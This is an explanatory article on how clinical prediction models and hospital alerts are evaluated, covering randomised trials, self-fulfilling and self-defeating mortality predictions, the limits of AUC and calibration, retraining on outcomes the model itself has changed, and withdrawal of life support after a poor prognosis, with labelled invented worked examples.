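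In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 patients die, five of them in palliative care, and deaths in palliative care are not counted, which leaves 15. After the hospital introduces alerts, the same 20 patients die, but nine of them are now in palliative care, so the count falls by 27% to 11 although nobody has lived longer. Nothing suggests that this happened in Toronto, but the hospital did send its palliative care team a daily list of newly flagged patients, so the alerts could have changed both who died and how staff classified the deaths.

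Earlier palliative care may benefit a patient who was going to die anyway. But the count of non-palliative deaths does not show whether patients survived or died in palliative care.

#### Stanford: patients on either side of a threshold

Patients just below an alert's threshold can be a fairer comparison group for those just above it. Stanford used the same Epic index as RWJBarnabas, with an alert at a score of 65. A patient who reaches 66 is probably very similar to one who peaks at 64, except that staff receive an alert about her. A regression discontinuity design compares patients on either side of such a threshold. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a study of 9,938 patients that used this design, the alert lowered the risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4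 percentage points.

This design can show what effect the alert had, but only for patients with scores near the threshold, not for someone with a score of 90. The outcome also depends partly on when staff decide to call the team or move a patient. Fewer calls could mean that fewer patients became critically ill, or that the alert led nurses and doctors to handle more problems themselves.

#### Randomised trials

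Random assignment gives the clearest evidence of cause because it makes the groups similar even in ways that nobody recorded. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in Taiwan with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. A model used an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate each patient's risk of death. Physicians in the alert group received a report and a warning if the patient's score was higher than 95% of scores in an earlier reference population. About one in ten patients in the emergency department and on the wards scored that high.

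Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Allowing for chance, the relative reduction in the death rate could be from 1% to 30%. The reduction was concentrated among patients with high-risk recordings, as expected if the warnings were responsible, and those patients also received more intensive care. Among patients with high-risk recordings, 0.2% of the alert group died from heart disease, compared with 2.4% of the other group. This difference is based on few deaths, so the true effect is probably smaller. Several of the researchers may profit if hospitals outside the Taiwanese military use the software.

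In the group without alerts, patients with high scores died more often of cancer and sepsis (the body's life-threatening reaction to infection), as well as heart disease. A warning could therefore concern someone with a treatable heart problem or someone in the last weeks of cancer, and the physician had to find out which.

Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reviewed nine studies of AI alerts and similar tools in use. Four reported fewer deaths, and of these only the Taiwanese trial was randomised. NEJM Journal Watch describes a larger cluster randomised trial that the review does not include. The trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, and tested a machine learning warning system based on nurses' notes and charting. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the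 others, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions.

Some of the Taiwanese researchers also tested an electrocardiogram alert for hearts that pump weakly, and *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports no difference in deaths. Still, the randomised evidence that a risk score can help prevent deaths is at least as good as the evidence that one can improve how people die.

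### Who decides what a high score means

Stanford and RWJBarnabas used the same index but gave staff different instructions for responding to it, so they judged it in opposite ways. At RWJBarnabas, the alert was supposed to work by prompting more visits from the rapid response team. Stanford counted fewer calls to that team as a success. Its alert went to the patient's own nurse and doctor, who met at once and worked through a checklist to try to prevent an emergency.

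*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 comparison using 362,926 hospital stays, ranks Epic's index below NEWS, the earlier version of the bedside score that English hospitals use. NEWS typically gave eight hours' warning at its high-risk threshold, and Epic's index gave one hour. If the New Jersey alerts did save lives, much of the benefit must have come from how staff responded to them. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the New Jersey study, credits "the partnership around the algorithm", which included staff training and two years or more of adjustment. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the group decided to alert the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the attending doctor.

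*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how a single "High risk" label in Toronto leads to both closer medical attention and possible palliative care. The label triggers a page to the ward's doctors, who are supposed to reassess the patient, and helps the charge nurse assign experienced nurses to the sickest people. Once a day, the system also adds newly flagged patients to the palliative care team's list, and the team asks the ward doctors whether a consultation would help.

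The developers trained the model to predict a single label that combines several events, including death on the ward, transfer to intensive care and transfer to palliative care. A patient can therefore score highly because similar past patients went to intensive care or because they went to palliative care. The man with the blood infection and the man with pancreatic cancer would need opposite plans despite having the same label.

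Who gets the label also depends on how much the staff can handle, as it did with the conversation alerts. The Toronto clinicians said they could accept about two false alerts for each correct one, and the developers set the "High risk" threshold with that in mind.

An older British study suggests that both responses can be right on the same ward. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, tested a system without machine learning that sent abnormal vital signs to a rapid response team. Calls to the team rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Orders not to attempt resuscitation also rose, from 99 to 135, while deaths fell from 173 to 147 among a slightly larger number of patients. This was another before-and-after study, so the system may not have caused either change.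 But the figures are consistent with the team treating some patients more intensively and agreeing with others, or their families, to limit treatment.

To make that choice, a doctor needs to know why the patient is getting worse, whether the cause is reversible and what the patient wants. In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) developed models that suggest treatments for deteriorating patients, a separate task from scoring their risk. A doctor cannot learn the patient's wishes from such models.

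At RWJBarnabas, the software does not call the rapid response team for patients already receiving comfort care. This spares dying people an unwanted emergency response and keeps the team free for others. But if doctors moved the man with the blood infection to comfort care because his score looked hopeless, the software would not call the team for him.

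## How a harmful prediction can go on looking accurate

If doctors moved the man with the blood infection to comfort care because of his high score, and he died, the hospital's records would show a correct prediction and no sign that antibiotics would probably have saved him.

The same thing can happen to a whole group of patients, and the model's AUC can rise as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of this. In its main example, which is hypothetical, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer to relieve their symptoms. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using it less. The centre decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, so researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour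 was growing before treatment.

Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts a lower chance of survival for them and the centre does not give them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. In the formal version of the example, slow-growing tumours do not respond at all, so the centre treats only the patients who gain nothing from it.

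### The radiotherapy example in numbers

The example has no survival figures, so the ones here are invented. Of 1,000 patients, half have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. The model gives patients with slow-growing tumours a 60% chance of surviving six months and those with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance, matching the centre's records from the years when everyone had radiotherapy. The centre then gives radiotherapy only to patients whose predicted chance is above 50%. Without it, 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months.

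| Tumour | Patients | Survived when all were treated | Survived with the model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 500 | 300 (60%) | 300 (60%) |
| Fast-growing | 500 | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 400 (40%) |

The new policy causes 100 more deaths. Because this model can give only two predictions, its AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who received the better prediction and the share of the dead who had received the worse one.

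When everyone had radiotherapy, 300 of the 500 survivors (60%) had slow-growing tumours and 300 of the 500 people who died (60%) had fast-growing ones, giving an AUC of 0.60. With the model in use, 300 of the 400 survivors (75%) had slow-growing tumours and 400 of the 600 people who died (67%) had fast-growing ones, giving an AUC of about 0.71.

A centre that judged the model by its AUC would conclude that it was working better than expected. The AUC rose only because one group did worse, which widened the gap in survival between the groups from 20 points to 40. If the centre had treated only fast-growing tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 50% with half as many people going through radiotherapy, but the AUC would have stayed at an unimpressive 0.60.

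### What counts as self-fulfilling

The radiotherapy model is both self-fulfilling and harmful, as van Amsterdam and colleagues define those terms. They call a model, together with its threshold, self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old policy.

Their first definition is broader than the everyday meaning of a self-fulfilling prediction, which is one that makes the predicted outcome more likely. A model that changed nobody's treatment would count as self-fulfilling because its AUC would stay the same. So would a model that helped patients with a good outlook do even better. A self-fulfilling model is therefore not necessarily harmful, and the danger comes from models that are both self-fulfilling and harmful.

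*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* uses a definition closer to the everyday meaning, in which a prediction fulfils itself if people find it credible, act on it, and thereby bring about the predicted outcome in a situation that their action can affect. It calls the prophecy "transformative" if the prediction changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about.

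In the earlier example, if radiotherapy never shortens a life, 300 of the 400 people with fast-growing tumours who died would have died even with it, so the prediction was operative for them. It was transformative for the other 100, who would have survived with radiotherapy. The centre cannot tell from its records which deaths were which, so it cannot learn that radiotherapy would have saved some of them.

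Doctors sometimes reserve treatment for patients with a better outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, which doctors use partly to avoid overtreating patients expected to do badly. Treating these patients less can be the right decision if treatment is futile for them, but an accurate score is not evidence that it is.

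*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a lower chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and their survival may worsen as a result. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer gives them the treatment.

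This can also happen when a model predicts outcomes other than death. Ewen Harrison, a specialist in medical informatics at Edinburgh, gives the example of knee replacement in pharmaphorum's *Why relying on AI outcome models may not be a good idea*. A hospital short of physiotherapists reserves intensive rehabilitation for patients whom a model expects to recover well. The others get fewer sessions and less encouragement and recover slowly, so the prediction looks accurate.

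Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a treatment helps some patients and harms none, and a hospital gives it only to those with the better predicted outlook, the model's AUC cannot fall. This holds whether the model was good or poor, so testing it beforehand on old records offers no protection. They then simulated many combinations of risk and treatment effect, keeping only treatments that help on average. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1, about as much as in the example above.

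### When a useful warning looks less accurate

A model can also lose accuracy because staff act successfully on its predictions. In another invented example, half of 1,000 ward patients are at high risk. Without special attention, 40% of the high-risk patients and 10% of the others die. The hospital then starts sending a senior doctor to every high-risk patient, and the share of them who die falls to 15%.

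Deaths on the ward fall from 250 to 125. The AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56, not much better than chance, and the positive predictive value falls from 40% to 15%. A manager who saw only the accuracy figures might switch the system off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model "beneficial self-defeating". If the alerts at RWJBarnabas lowered mortality, the index behind them probably looks less accurate there than it did before the alerts.

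They suggest this might explain part of the poor results Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 for a widely used sepsis prediction model. The model may equally have failed to work well in a new hospital. The AUC alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

To separate the cases, a hospital needs to know whom it treats now, whom it treated before, and whether the AUC rose or fell. This table rearranges the one in their paper:

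| Who gets treatment with the model | Who got it before | Whose care changed | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a better outlook | Everyone | Worse outlook, who lost treatment | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a better outlook | No one | Better outlook, who gained it | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at higher risk | Everyone | Lower risk, who lost it | Beneficial | Harmful |
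| Patients at higher risk | No one | Higher risk, who gained it | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy centre is in the top row and the ward with the senior doctor is in the bottom row. The same reasoning applies to every row. A rising AUC, for example, means that the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart, and only one group's care has changed. If that group had the worse outlook, its outcomes must have got worse, and if it had the better outlook, they must have improved.

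The table implies that, for a treatment that helps everyone at least a little, the AUC will rise if staff give it to patients with a better outlook and fall if they give it to patients at higher risk. The hospital already knows which group gets the treatment. Whether the model harms anyone depends on whether it led staff to add treatment or take it away, and the AUC moves in the same direction in both cases.

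Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to check whether a model did harm when a hospital has already deployed it without a proper trial. They do not recommend it for evaluating new models.

### Models that stay calibrated

Calibration gives a better warning than the AUC in the radiotherapy example. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% survived, so comparing the two figures would show that something had changed.

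The reason is general. For any group of patients:

change in survival = (share treated now − share treated before) × (survival with treatment − survival without it)

For fast-growing tumours, the change in survival is (0 − 1) × (40% − 20%), a loss of 20 percentage points. A model calibrated on the old records predicted the group's old survival, so it can be calibrated on the new records only if survival has not changed. That requires one of the two brackets to be zero, meaning that either the group gets the same treatment as before or the treatment makes no difference to its survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for deciding on treatment.

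That conclusion is too strong for palliative care. It concerns only the outcome the model predicts, and a treatment may affect patients in other ways. If radiotherapy did nothing for anyone's survival, a model that led doctors to stop it could spare people the side effects and stay perfectly calibrated. A hospital that uses a mortality prediction to prompt palliative care does not usually aim to change when people die. If deaths still match the predictions and patients are in less pain, the model has worked as the hospital intended.

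Stable calibration also does not prove that nobody was harmed. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 50% chance of survival, and treatment raises the chance by ten points for half of them and lowers it by ten points for the others. If the hospital withdraws the treatment, overall survival stays at 50% and the model remains as well calibrated as before, but fifty patients are worse off and fifty are better off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave for later work the question of harm to subgroups that a model's inputs do not identify.

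### What the theory assumes

The proofs assume that the hospital treated either everyone or no one before it had the model. They also assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, which divides patients into two groups. Finally, they assume that the mix of patients stays the same and that the hospital decides whom to treat strictly by the threshold.

Real hospitals meet none of these conditions. Doctors at the Pennsylvania clinics were already having conversations with some patients, the model uses hundreds of features, and most flags led to no documented conversation. Conversations also became more common among unflagged patients, so care changed in both groups and the table does not apply.

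*Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) addresses the last assumption. It distinguishes two reasons a patient may not receive the care a model recommends. The clinician may modify the recommendation, and the hospital may be unable to carry out what the clinician intends. Since either, both or neither can happen, the same model can be used in four ways, each with its own effect on patients. A hospital that records only whether the model was switched on cannot tell which of the four occurred.

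In the radiotherapy example, if doctors ignored the model for a random half of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 30% of all patients with such tumours would survive. Overall survival would be 45% instead of 40%, and the AUC would be about 0.65, so both the harm and the misleading rise in accuracy would be smaller. Doctors who could recognise the patients likely to respond to radiotherapy might prevent the harm altogether. The theory therefore shows that good accuracy after deployment is no evidence that a model avoids this kind of harm, but it does not show how often real models cause it.

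Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster randomised trial, which compares patients' outcomes rather than measuring the model's accuracy. They add that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring deployed models seems to focus on predictive performance, which would not reveal that a self-fulfilling model is harmful.

### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

When a model's predictions stop matching outcomes, the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent records. At the radiotherapy centre, that would hide the problem. The new model would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance of survival instead of 40%. That is still below the 50% threshold, so they would still go without radiotherapy, and 20% of them would survive. The retrained model would be well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.71, and every later retraining would produce the same model.

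Computer scientists call predictions that change outcomes performative. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes the long debate over whether such predictions can be accurate. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people react to them. In 1954 other economists proved that a forecast can influence events and still be calibrated.

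Perdomo and colleagues gave the subject its present mathematical form in 2020. In their framework, the data depend on which model is deployed. A model is performatively stable if, once it is deployed, no other model would fit the resulting data better. The retrained radiotherapy model is stable in this sense.

In his 2025 paper, Perdomo proves that developers can always find predictions that are calibrated against the outcomes they help to produce. This is consistent with the result about models that stay calibrated, which concerns one unchanged model tested on both old and new records. Perdomo's model has to match only the new ones. He also proves that such a model can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

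A variation on the radiotherapy example shows that a well-calibrated model can still lead to worse outcomes for patients. Two hypothetical hospitals have identical patients, and both treat anyone whose predicted chance of survival is above 30%. The first hospital trained its model on records from years when everyone had radiotherapy. The model predicts a 40% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital treats them, and 40% survive. The second hospital trained its model on records from years when these patients went untreated. Its model predicts a 20% chance, so the hospital does not treat them, and 20% survive.

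Both models are perfectly calibrated and will remain so. The second hospital's model is more accurate, with an AUC of 0.71 against 0.60. It also has a lower squared error, a common measure of the gap between predictions and outcomes, at 0.20 against 0.24. But the second hospital has 100 more deaths per 1,000 patients. Its model is more accurate because nearly certain deaths are easier to predict, so a developer who chose between the models by accuracy would choose the one whose use leads to more deaths.

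*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports a related result from simulations. Models that account for how their own predictions may affect the outcome can be much more accurate. But the same model can steer people towards quite different outcomes, depending on the rule for choosing which prediction to announce. Somebody has to decide whether that rule should favour accuracy or a good result for the person.

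#### Scores that bring more help

Retraining causes a different problem when a high score leads to more treatment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts this situation with one in which a high score leads to less treatment. A hospital that predicts readmissions hopes to prevent them, and if it succeeds, the predictions turn out to be wrong. A doctor who uses a mortality model to judge that care is futile may bring about the death it predicted.

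*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) examines predictions that lead to preventive action. In one example, a risk assessment in an unvaccinated population leads to widespread flu vaccination. A new assessment the following year finds few cases and could suggest that vaccination is no longer necessary. In another, a model shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, and doctors take patients off it. A model retrained on those patients, whose original records still list the drug, would underestimate its danger.

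Repeated retraining can make predictions swing back and forth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a group of patients die without extra treatment and 8% die with it, and that a hospital gives the extra treatment to anyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more. The first model predicts a 30% risk for the group, so the hospital treats them and 8% die. A model retrained on those results predicts 8%, so the hospital stops the extra treatment and 30% die. The next model predicts 30% again.

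Liley and colleagues prove that predictions will alternate between two values in this way if the response to the score is strong enough. If the response is weaker, the predictions settle at the risk that remains after doctors have acted on them. Neither pattern generally leads to the fewest bad outcomes for the available resources. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can make it look less accurate, so a hospital might reject an improvement.

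Their mathematics assumes that a higher score brings more help. When a higher score leads to less help, as at the radiotherapy centre, retraining confirms the first decision instead of reversing it. That is worse for patients, because people will at least notice a model whose predictions swing from year to year.

#### Keeping some outcomes unaffected

The most practical remedy in Liley and colleagues' paper is a hold-out set, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom the hospital does not calculate a score. Their outcomes show what happens without the model, so developers can safely retrain on them and measure whether the model helps, but these patients miss any benefit from it. The Pennsylvania clinics still waiting for messages in the 2019 trial served much the same purpose, but records from later years include any effect the messages had.

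*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that developers instead try to correct for the effect by giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would reduce the problem, but the patients who then carry the most weight are not a random sample. Those whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction were probably fitter than the rest, or had families who insisted, and a model trained mainly on them could be too optimistic about everyone else.

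Data from a randomised trial are safer for measuring a model's accuracy. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) describes a way to estimate a model's AUC from a trial even though the intervention has changed some of the outcomes. One of its tests compares Epic's readmission model with an older index, using a trial in which a hospital randomly assigned discharged patients to receive check-in phone calls or not.

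Hospitals cannot run a new trial every time they update a model. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use a trial of an old model to estimate limits on the effect of a new one. The method assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse result than a wrong one, and that a prediction cannot change whether the thing it predicts is true. These assumptions suit diagnosis, since software that reads a scan does not change whether the scan shows pneumonia. Neither is safe for predictions of death, which can become correct because doctors acted on them.

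More generally, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Performative Learning Theory* a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. If a hospital's staff respond strongly to a mortality model, the hospital's records will show less about what would have happened without that response.

### Have palliative care flags shortened lives?

The messages in the Pennsylvania clinics could shorten a life even though they did not tell oncologists to withhold anything. After a conversation, a patient may decide to stop chemotherapy or stay out of intensive care, and her oncologist may become less inclined to offer either. If the treatment would have prolonged her life, she will die sooner, and her death will make the model look accurate. The 35.2% of flagged patients who died may or may not include such cases.

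A prediction of death could also lengthen a patient's life if it leads to earlier palliative care. The 2010 lung cancer trial suggested that such care prolongs survival, although the later Cochrane review did not confirm this. A prediction could also help by leading doctors to withhold late chemotherapy, which can hasten death.

Randomised trials can help here because they compare deaths in one group of patients with deaths in another, rather than with predictions. Parikh and colleagues report that in the Tennessee trial of automatic referral, 92 of the 296 patients in the referral clinics (31.1%) died within 24 weeks, compared with 87 of 266 in the usual-care clinics (32.7%). Survival over the whole period did not differ either. Referring many more people to palliative care therefore caused no visible rise in deaths.

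The trial was much too small to rule out a modest effect on deaths. The researchers based its size on visits to a palliative care specialist, which required only 360 patients. A simple calculation from the death counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of referral, from a death rate about 9 percentage points lower to one 6 points higher. At the upper end, the system would have caused about 18 extra deaths among the 296 patients. The true interval is wider because the trial assigned whole clinics, and patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another.

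The trial makes a very large harm unlikely. A 20-point loss in survival, like that of the patients denied radiotherapy in the example, would almost certainly have shown up.

Harm to the patients who saw a specialist is harder to rule out. Only about 36 in every 100 patients in the referral clinics had a visit because of the new system. If referral affected deaths only through those visits, 6 extra deaths per 100 patients overall would mean about 17 extra deaths per 100 patients who had such a visit. Nothing suggests a harm that large, and earlier trials of palliative care make it implausible, but this trial alone cannot rule it out.

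To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 32.7% to 34.7%, researchers would need nearly 9,000 patients in each group, and more if they assigned whole clinics instead of individual patients. The planned US trial with more than 78,000 hospital patients may come close to that precision if its investigators compare deaths.

The Tennessee result also applies only partly to mortality predictions, because the software there scored need, not risk of death. A message that a patient has a high risk of dying might affect an oncologist's treatment decisions more than a need score would. The evidence covers only 24 weeks and two kinds of cancer.

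Even a much larger trial could not show by counting deaths alone whether an increase was a harm. Some patients would rather have a shorter time at home than a longer one in treatment, and an honest conversation may help them choose it. Others may die sooner because their doctors gave up on them. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to find out what each patient had been offered and had wanted.

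## Withdrawing life support after a poor prognosis

A palliative care flag can shorten a life only indirectly, through the conversations and choices that follow it. A forecast in intensive care can lead to death much more directly. Doctors and families may turn off a ventilator because of it, and the patient usually dies soon afterwards.

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an invented patient, Hans, who is 62 when his heart stops. Doctors restart it, but his brain has gone without oxygen and he stays in a coma. Over the next few days, tests suggest severe brain damage. His doctors expect that if he ever regains consciousness, his quality of life will be extremely poor. The doctors and his family decide to withdraw treatment, and he dies.

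The hospital's records now list Hans's prognosis as correct, and they would do so even if he would have woken up a week later with continued treatment. When tests point to recovery, doctors continue treatment and find out if the prediction was wrong. They therefore see the results of too much optimism, which can be very distressing, but almost never those of too much pessimism. Mertens and colleagues think this may gradually make doctors and researchers more inclined to predict a poor outcome.

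According to the ethics paper *Burying our mistakes*, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Doctors may withhold a ventilator, a monitor for pressure inside the skull or an operation from a patient they expect to do badly.

### A worked example of contaminated records

Suppose 100 patients are in a coma after similar injuries. Doctors stop treatment for 80 of them, and all 80 die. They continue treatment for the other 20, of whom 12 (60%) die. The hospital records a mortality of 92%.

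Nobody knows how many of the 80 would have died with continued treatment. The table gives three possibilities:

| If treatment had continued for the 80 | Deaths among the 80 | Deaths among all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them would have lived | 0 | 12 |
| They would have died at the same rate as the other 20 | 48 | 60 |
| All of them would have died | 80 | 92 |

Mortality with full treatment could therefore lie anywhere from 12% to 92%. In general, if doctors withdraw treatment from a share w of the patients, and a share m of the rest die, then:

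recorded mortality = w + (1 − w) × m

lowest possible mortality with full treatment = (1 − w) × m

The difference between the two is w, which is 80 percentage points here. Collecting more records, even from 100,000 such patients, would not narrow it. The 60% in the middle row is probably too low, since doctors presumably continued treatment for the patients with the best prospects.

A model trained on these records would give similar patients a 92% risk of death. If the hospital then withdrew treatment from everyone with a predicted risk of 90% or more, all of the next 100 such patients would die, and a model retrained on their records would predict a 100% risk. The radiotherapy centre's model reinforced itself in the same way, but some of the patients denied treatment there survived, whereas here there would be no survivors to show that the model was wrong.

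*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,391 patients at a centre in Pittsburgh who were in a coma after cardiac arrest. Of these, 620 (26%) woke up and left hospital, and another 1,431 died in circumstances that left their prospects uncertain. If all 1,431 had recovered, the share of good outcomes would have been 86%. That upper limit is unrealistic, because 564 of them died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, although doctors may have treated some of these patients less intensively. For the other 867, doctors withdrew treatment because they expected a poor neurological outcome. Counting only those 867 as possible recoveries puts the share between 26% and 62%.

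The same errors can pass from an old test to a new one. Researchers usually check a new test on patients whose doctors are relying on established tests. If an established test wrongly points to a poor outcome, the doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies. A new test that made the same mistake would then appear correct.

Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7% for one established test, which checks whether the brain responds to electrical stimulation of a nerve. Doctors may also see the new test's result and withdraw life support because of it, which makes the test look even more accurate. Only nine of the 73 studies in one review reported keeping the results from the treating doctors. Once hospitals adopt the new test, its results and the deaths that follow become training data for the next model.

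Researchers have tried leaving out everyone whose treatment stopped, but the remaining patients are no longer typical. They have also tried giving extra weight to similar patients who continued, so that each of the 20 in the example counts as five. This gives a mortality of 60%, which is correct only if the two groups were alike in every way that matters, including what the doctors saw at the bedside. The method also fails if no similar patient continued.

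Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023) compared several approaches in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest* because they were concerned that withdrawing treatment biases models trained on hospital records. Data from countries where doctors rarely withdraw treatment avoid much of this bias, although doctors there may still treat some patients less intensively.

### Who might have recovered

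Long before hospitals used machine learning, researchers warned that withdrawing life support could make a poor prognosis come true. In *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies* (2001), Becker, Baxter and Cohen concluded that the level of medical support was the most important factor in how patients with bleeding in the brain fared, and that withdrawing support from those expected to do badly biases predictive models. Some patients whom doctors would traditionally have considered hopeless recovered reasonably well with aggressive treatment. The link between support and outcome may partly reflect how ill the patients were, because doctors tend to do more for those with better prospects.

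A later study followed 109 brain haemorrhage patients who received full treatment. Within 30 days, 20.2% of them died, according to UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching site for emergency doctors. The ICH Score, a simple scale for grading these haemorrhages, had predicted about 50%. The scale ranked the patients well, since those with higher scores died more often, but it greatly overestimated their risk.

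One likely reason is that prognostic models for brain haemorrhage do not account for early limits on treatment, as NEJM Journal Watch points out. But the 109 patients came from a group of 417, of whom 148 had do-not-resuscitate orders before the fifth day. Those who received full treatment may have had better prospects to begin with.

#### Cardiac arrest

The most widely cited estimate for cardiac arrest comes from a 2016 study of 4,265 patients who were alive an hour after reaching hospital. The study used records from a trial at 151 North American hospitals between 2007 and 2009. Doctors withdrew treatment from 1,626 of the patients because of a poor neurological prognosis, including 919 within about three days of the arrest.

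The researchers matched each patient whose treatment was withdrawn early with another who had a similar estimated probability of early withdrawal but whose treatment continued longer. They calculated that probability from facts such as age, heart rhythm and time until the heart restarted. Among the 916 matched patients, 25% left hospital alive and 16% left with fairly good function. A second calculation gave 26% and 16%, the figures NEJM Journal Watch reports. If the same pattern held across the United States, early withdrawal would lead to about 2,300 extra deaths a year, including nearly 1,500 people who might have recovered well.

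These estimates could be too high, because the researchers matched patients mostly on facts about their past health and the arrest. If doctors withdrew treatment after seeing severe damage on a scan or a lack of reflexes, the matched patients were less badly injured than those who died. The estimates could also be too low, because doctors later withdrew treatment from some of the matched patients, some of whom might otherwise have survived.

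Elmer and colleagues used expert judgment instead of matching. Thirty-eight experts from several countries reviewed the 1,431 uncertain Pittsburgh deaths in groups of three or four. They looked at scans and brain recordings and estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more.

That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because 1% is a low threshold and only one expert had to reach it. The typical estimate was below 1%. At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in 203 cases (14%), and all the experts did so in only 18. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and they had learned to make prognoses in the same conditions as other doctors, without finding out when their pessimistic prognoses were wrong. They typically gave a better than even chance to 30 patients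 who had in fact recovered and whose cases were hidden among the others, but nobody can check their estimates for the patients who died.

#### Head injury

*Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders, 2024) used matching to study patients with severe head injuries, with data from TRACK-TBI, a US research project that follows people with brain injuries. According to Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024), the team used the records of 1,392 intensive care patients at 18 trauma centres to calculate how likely each patient was to have life support withdrawn.

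The team matched 80 of the 90 patients who died after withdrawal to similar patients whose treatment had continued. Of the 56 patients with continued treatment whom researchers followed to six months, 31 (55%) died. More than 30% of the survivors, or at least eight of the 56, regained at least partial independence. Among the matched patients with the highest probability of withdrawal, nobody had reached partial independence at six months, but two had by a year.

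The groups are too small for precise figures, and the prospects of the other ten patients are unknown because the team found no match for them. The evidence is strongest against deciding early, and more than 30% of the withdrawals happened within three days of the injury. UPMC's *Timing of recovery after severe traumatic brain injury* (2026), which made a similar comparison and followed patients for two years, reports that patients often recovered later than early prognoses allow for.

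### Waiting and combining tests

Most patients who recover well after cardiac arrest wake within three or four days. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, summarise the international guidelines, which advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours before making a neurological prognosis and then to combine several kinds of evidence. The evidence includes:

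- reflexes of the pupils and the surface of the eye
- the brain's electrical activity
- its response to nerve stimulation
- a blood protein that injured nerve cells release
- brain scans

The 2021 European guidelines call for at least two unfavourable results before doctors consider a poor outcome likely after cardiac arrest. A current international trial follows these guidelines. Under its protocol, *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, doctors should not withdraw treatment for neurological reasons alone before 72 hours. For severe brain injury in general, the Neurocritical Care Society also recommends waiting at least 72 hours before deciding to withdraw treatment, according to *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*.

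Doctors often do not wait long before withdrawing life support. At the Pittsburgh centre, half of the withdrawals for neurological reasons came within 76 hours of the arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. Elmer and colleagues also cite research suggesting that most US patients die before doctors can reliably estimate their outcome, and without having had the recommended tests.

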